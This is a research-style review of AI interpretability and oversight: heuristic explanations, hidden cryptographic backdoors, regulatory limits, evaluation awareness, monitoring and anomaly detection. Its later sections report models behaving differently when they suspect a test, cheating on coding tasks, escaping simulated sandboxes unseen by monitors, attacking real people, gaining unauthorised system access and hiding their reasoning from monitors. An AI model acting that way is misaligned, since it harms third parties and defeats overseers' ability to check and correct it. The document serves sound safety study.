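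Random networks are the easy case because most of the complicated statistics are small enough to ignore. Training can make particular ones important, so the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training, updating it whenever the weights change.

Even if this works, the result will be an estimate, not a proof, and it may miss whatever the explanation leaves out. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* warns that a method that searches for explanations of good performance need not explain scheming, meaning hidden plans that don't affect the network's performance during training. The method can't simply explain everything else too, because most of what doesn't affect performance is irrelevant.

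### Proving that nothing is hidden

To trust an answer, an overseer may need to know that nothing hidden in the network would change it, whatever else the input contained. This is a single property, but it involves every component that could affect the answer and every input that could activate those components.

Such a claim may have no short proof even if it is true. Suppose a network behaves normally unless a cryptographic hash of its 200-bit input, which is a scrambled version that looks random, matches a 256-bit code stored in the weights. If someone chose the code at random, the expected number of matching inputs is $2^{200-256}$, or about one in 70 quadrillion. The network therefore almost certainly never misbehaves, but nobody knows how to prove this without trying essentially all $2^{200}$ inputs.

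Suppose instead that someone picked a secret input, scrambled it and stored the result as the code. That input triggers the bad behavior, but nobody can tell from the weights that such an input exists. A heuristic explanation that treats the code as random gives the same reassuring estimate for both networks. This is one reason ARC expects to have to construct explanations during training, when it may be possible to see a backdoor being built.

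Even proving one property of a network may require a very long proof. If every true statement of the form "no input makes this network do that" had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most researchers doubt.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) suggests that the situation may be better when such a statement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no reason for it. It considers reversible circuits that map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output. We would therefore expect about $2^n$ of them to do so, or about a million for $n=20$, so if none do, there is presumably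 a reason.

ARC conjectures that this reason always fits in a short text that a computer can check quickly. The check must reject at least 99% of random circuits, whatever text accompanies them, but it doesn't have to be a proof. Even if the conjecture is true, someone has to find the text. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that good explanations exist for what neural networks do. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

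A short proof is still possible when the network's design limits what any hidden part can do. If no path of connections leads from a component to an answer, the component can't change that answer, and the proof only has to list the connections. This may be practical for very sparse networks, but in a dense network nearly everything is connected to everything else.

When the connections are weak, a proof can add up the largest effect each one could have. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points and each of 1,000 other components can change that lead by at most 0.001. Together they can change it by at most 1 point, so the answer cannot change. With 10,000 components, the worst case is 10 points and the proof fails, even though independent effects with random signs would typically add up to only about 0.1 points.

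A property is easiest to prove when every output has to pass through a simple final step, like the clamp. For example, engineers can add a filter that sets the probability of certain tokens to zero before the model samples one. The proof that the model never produces those tokens is then a few lines long, however large the model is and whatever behavior is hidden in it. But the filter needs a definition of the forbidden outputs that is simple enough to check, and nobody knows how to write one for dishonest advice.

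## Is faithfulness on the relevant inputs enough for oversight?

Nobody can yet prove that a large network has no hidden aims, and a short explanation of everything it does may not exist. AI overseers therefore work with explanations and tests that cover only some inputs. Some researchers think this is enough if the inputs are well chosen. Others expect the most dangerous behavior to occur on the inputs left out.

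### Rules that assume incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang argue from their inequality that complete faithfulness must be given up in most cases, because the tasks people want AI to do are complex, nobody will accept poor performance, and an explanation too long to read is useless. They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of an AI's behavior that matter for its use, and that governments and companies should design their rules assuming explanations will stay incomplete.

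There is an exception when a simpler substitute is good enough for the job. A bank, for example, could decide on loans with a short table of points instead of a neural network. The table would explain the system completely because it would be the system, but its decisions would be less accurate.

It is sensible to assume, as a precaution, that explanations are incomplete. Explaining only the important parts is harder, because someone has to decide what is important without knowing what the rest of the network does. Suppose a coding assistant writes good code for everyone except one company, whose programs it quietly sabotages. An explanation of how it normally writes code would seem to cover everything important, but it would leave out the sabotage.

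### An impossibility theorem for regulators

Rao states a theorem that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error.

The proof starts from the fact that no human-sized explanation of a sufficiently complex network can be exact. The next step is the claim that the error stops being negligible as the network gets more complex. The only support for this step is the lower bound on worst-case error from the section on counting arguments. That bound depends on how far apart the possible outputs are and not on the network's complexity $K(f)$.

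A simple function shows that the claim is false. Let $s(x)$ be a table of coin tosses, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let

$$f(x)=0.5+0.001\,s(x).$$

With 40 switches as input, $K(f)$ is about a trillion bits, and adding switches makes it as large as we like. But the explanation "$f$ always outputs 0.5" is never wrong by more than 0.001.

A weaker version of the theorem is true. Regulators who allow every possible system can't promise a human-sized explanation with a small error for each one, because some systems, such as a random table of 40 switches, have no such explanation. This doesn't show that such an explanation is impossible for the systems companies want to sell.

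Rao also recommends error limits that get stricter as the risk rises, and presents this as an optimality theorem. For a risk level $i$ with a maximum explanation length of $k_i$ bits, the proof sets the tolerance to

$$\delta_i=\min\{\delta : \kappa_f(\delta)\le k_i\},$$

the smallest error that any explanation of that length can reach. But people who read explanations of dangerous systems have no better memories than anyone else. If $k_i$ is the same at every level, the formula gives every level the same tolerance. The stricter limits come from Rao's assumption that riskier uses call for smaller errors, which is reasonable but isn't a mathematical result.

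A regulator could instead base the tolerance on how much harm an error might do. A company would then show that its system qualifies by producing an explanation that meets the limit. Failing to produce one wouldn't prove that none exists, and by Chaitin's theorem that may be impossible to prove, but the regulator could withhold approval without a proof.

Rao's most useful proposal is to set separate requirements for each purpose an explanation serves. Each would specify which inputs the explanation must cover, how large its error may be, and what form and length it may have. Someone whose loan application was rejected needs an explanation that holds for similar applications, while an auditor needs one that covers many kinds of applicant. The proposal therefore depends heavily on choosing the right inputs.

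### What the EU AI Act asks for

Rao suggests that some rules may already be impossible to satisfy. One example is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which Rao describes as requiring high-risk systems to stay accurate while being transparent enough for users to "interpret the system's output".

The article requires less than a faithful explanation of the network. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must ensure "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". Most of the article is about the instructions for use, which must cover matters such as the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features of the system that help explain its output.

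Article 13 doesn't limit an explanation's length or error. The Act's accuracy requirement in Article 15 concerns how well the system does its job, not how closely an explanation matches the system. A theorem about the trade-off between length and error therefore doesn't show that the two articles conflict. They would be impossible to satisfy only if a court took "interpret" to mean predicting every output from a short text.

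### Pragmatic interpretability

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has also given up on complete explanations, for practical reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and which researchers can do on today's models.

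Google DeepMind advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or steering it by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. It recommends designing new methods only if these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

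Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't expect these methods to reveal everything. Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, podcast host Rob Wiblin explains the hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help, as long as other safety techniques fill the gaps.

A tool's chance of detecting a harmful plan depends on which concepts it misses, as well as how many. Suppose a plan involves five concepts, and a tool detects each with 90% probability, independently of the others. It then misses all five only once in 100,000 times. A tool that works perfectly on nine of ten equally large topics and not at all on the tenth also detects 90% of concepts, but it always misses a plan that involves only the tenth topic.

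*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes keeping interpretability tools but judging them by a downstream metric that the researchers choose. A proxy task has its own set of inputs, so success on it supports a claim about real dangers only if those inputs are similar enough to the ones where the dangers arise. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects instead that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind does leave room for curiosity-driven work, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to check the results.

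Researchers have not settled on one approach. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs.

### Tests that a model can recognize

All these proposals rely on test inputs that resemble the inputs a system will receive in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently on each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, describes one test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

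An explanation that is right whenever the model suspects a test and wrong whenever it doesn't would have an error rate of 4% on the tests, because the model suspected a test in 96% of them. In real use, its error rate would be 90% if the model suspected a test only 10% of the time, but still 4% if the model were as suspicious as it was on the tests. So the 96% figure alone doesn't show how well the model can tell a test from real use, or whether its suspicion changes what it does.

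A small experiment suggests that suspicion of being tested can change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

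Across all the temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, far less than any other model peralice tried. But it took shortcuts on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. An explanation of Fable 5.2 as a model that hardly ever cheats would therefore fit most of the temptation tests but fail on the ordinary task. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

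Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), describes an audit in which an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavior. A judge model then scored how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

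Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

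Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. Testing can also miss rare triggers, even when the model doesn't recognize the tests.

Testers can make tests more realistic by copying inputs exactly from real use, so that nothing in them marks them as tests. But records of ordinary use contain few opportunities to do serious harm, and testers can't give an untested model real opportunities to cause it. Testers can also use steering to make the model less likely to detect a test, but they then have to show that the steering changed nothing else.

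Overseers can also monitor the model during real use, so they don't have to guess in advance which inputs will matter. The monitor, usually another AI model, checks the model's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

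凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't detect this kind of work.

AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So monitoring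 still works to some extent, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the study on weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for the higher goal of fully understanding how neural networks work.

One argument is that understanding the mechanism helps most when different hypotheses predict the same outward behavior, as they may when a model is scheming. Gao compares this to finding a bug in a program. Printing a few values at a time gives an incomplete and often misleading picture, while a debugger shows the program's inner state step by step and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The other argument is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to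 stop working.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. One test is causal scrubbing. If an explanation implies that some part of the network's internal activity doesn't matter for an input, researchers replace that activity with activity from another input and check whether performance stays the same. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest such tests the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

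Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. The 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the new circuits come from models the team trained to be easy to understand, so part of the improvement comes from the models. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, as a step toward understanding larger ones, but accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

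A commenter on the post doubts that "full understanding" makes sense as a goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about the AI, it is impossible, because AI systems inherit more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head. The measurements of memorized facts support this point.

Perhaps a person could instead look up only the details relevant to each question, as one does with an encyclopedia. The commenter replies that this still requires an argument that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and such an argument has to cover all the detail again. A reader can usually trust one encyclopedia article without checking unrelated ones, but nobody knows whether a network's parts are that independent.

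A third version would need only strong but imperfect arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but real networks make it hard. They contain attention heads that work against the right answer. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, which hides what the first one did. The commenter also asks how this version would differ from pragmatic interpretability. The two sides agree on more than the names suggest, since the commenter likes most of the research that Gao describes and wants it to continue.

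Another comment gives a reason to prefer deeper understanding even if it stays incomplete. If developers use an interpretability tool to detect bad thoughts and then train the model until the tool stops finding any, the model may learn to hide them. The tool would still be faithful to the old network but not to the new one. The commenter thinks a full account of the mechanism might be harder to evade.

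No one knows whether full understanding is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate the hope that it is possible as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on it. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that an AI's reasoning follows specific steps that people can understand. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports much more funding for interpretability, but its guess is that the field is only 1/50th to 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

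### An alarm for unfamiliar workings

ARC has proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to use an explanation that holds only on trusted inputs, where people are confident that the network behaves well. A program finds an explanation of why the network behaves well on those inputs. People don't need to be able to read this explanation. For each new input, the program checks whether the same explanation accounts for the network's output, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

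Suppose a network predicts whether a security camera will show a diamond in its vault. On trusted inputs, it predicts that the diamond will be visible because the diamond is there. A thief then takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The network, which also represents the photograph internally, makes the same prediction for a different reason. A check on outputs would not detect the change, but the explanation that fit the trusted inputs would no longer be correct.

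This is a much weaker requirement. The explanation must be faithful on the trusted inputs, and the program must be able to detect any failures on other inputs.

However, when a network works in an unusual way, the result is often harmless. The circuit for indirect objects failed on an ordinary sentence about a necklace, so an alarm based on it would have been false. In a billion uses, an alarm with a 1% false-positive rate goes off by mistake about ten million times. If the network does something dangerous once in a million uses and the alarm catches every case, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real.

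The method also depends on the trusted inputs. If the network classified all of them as tests, that may be part of why it behaved well, and the alarm could then go off whenever it classifies a situation as real. And if the network did something harmful on the trusted inputs without anyone noticing, that behavior would count as normal in the explanation.

For now, the main obstacle is finding the explanation. ARC has not yet fully explained even its trained network with 432 parameters, and no program exists that could explain a large language model.

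### Explanations that machines read

If AI assistants read the explanations, length matters much less. An assistant could study an explanation thousands of books long and answer a person's questions about it. The same lower bounds still apply to what the person reads, so no book-length summary would be enough to predict everything the network does. But a single answer can be short, and the person has to trust that the assistant found everything relevant.

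A recent search by Anthropic shows both why people need such help and how it can go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-run search had picked out about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search had missed some transcripts that belonged in the set, and a fourth incident was among them. Anthropic noticed the omission only while preparing transcripts for an outside organization.

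Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that catches each incident with 47% probability would still find all four about 5% of the time. The reviewer was also Claude, so it might share the blind spots of the Claude models it was checking, or might not report everything it found.

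People can check an assistant without reading everything themselves by hiding known problems in the material and counting how many it finds. If it finds all of 300 hidden problems, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar ones. But the assistant may recognize the planted problems as a test, and real problems may be of a different kind. When the assistant's conclusion comes with a formal proof, a small program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the assistant, but most conclusions about large networks have no such proof. Barez and colleagues discuss guardrails for automated interpretability and ways to combine it with human analysis.

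### Debugging, auditing and hidden aims

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on what people want to do with it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by AISI, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. Different goals within this work call for different kinds of faithfulness:

| Purpose | Inputs that matter | What the explanation must get right |
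|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The failing input and similar ones | The cause of the failure |
| Auditing for a known harm | Everything that users could send | Every harmful output, with few false alarms |
| Ruling out hidden aims | Everything, including situations that testers can't stage | Every mechanism that could serve such an aim |

For debugging, an explanation only needs to hold on a narrow range of inputs. An engineer already has an input that causes the failure, and can change the suspected part of the network and run that input again. If the failure persists, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete, and the main loss is time.

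Auditing for a known harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, calls for one-sided faithfulness. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the network's output on input $x$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the explanation predicts harm. The audit then needs

$$g(x)\ge h(x)\quad\text{for every input a user could send.}$$

The explanation is allowed to predict harm where there is none, but false alarms have to be rare enough for it to be useful, since "every output is harmful" also satisfies the condition. A small average error isn't enough, because people who want harmful outputs choose inputs to get them. But the auditor can ignore everything about the network that is unrelated to this harm, and for some harms a filter or a short proof may suffice.

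But researchers who search a network for something they expect to find can easily turn up misleading evidence of it, according to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers. A network contains a lot of computation that merely correlates with any plausible hypothesis. An auditor who finds an apparent "weapons" signal therefore has to check that blocking it changes the outputs.

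Ruling out hidden aims is much harder, because good behavior on test inputs is consistent with both a model that has good aims and one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If researchers knew which components produced a deception, explaining that small part of the network could be enough to detect when the deception was happening. But they would have to explain the rest of the network to show that no other part produces deception.

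Companies currently make a weaker argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment present across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in some situations, it claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Its stated limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment of the second kind is harder to find and more harmful than expected.
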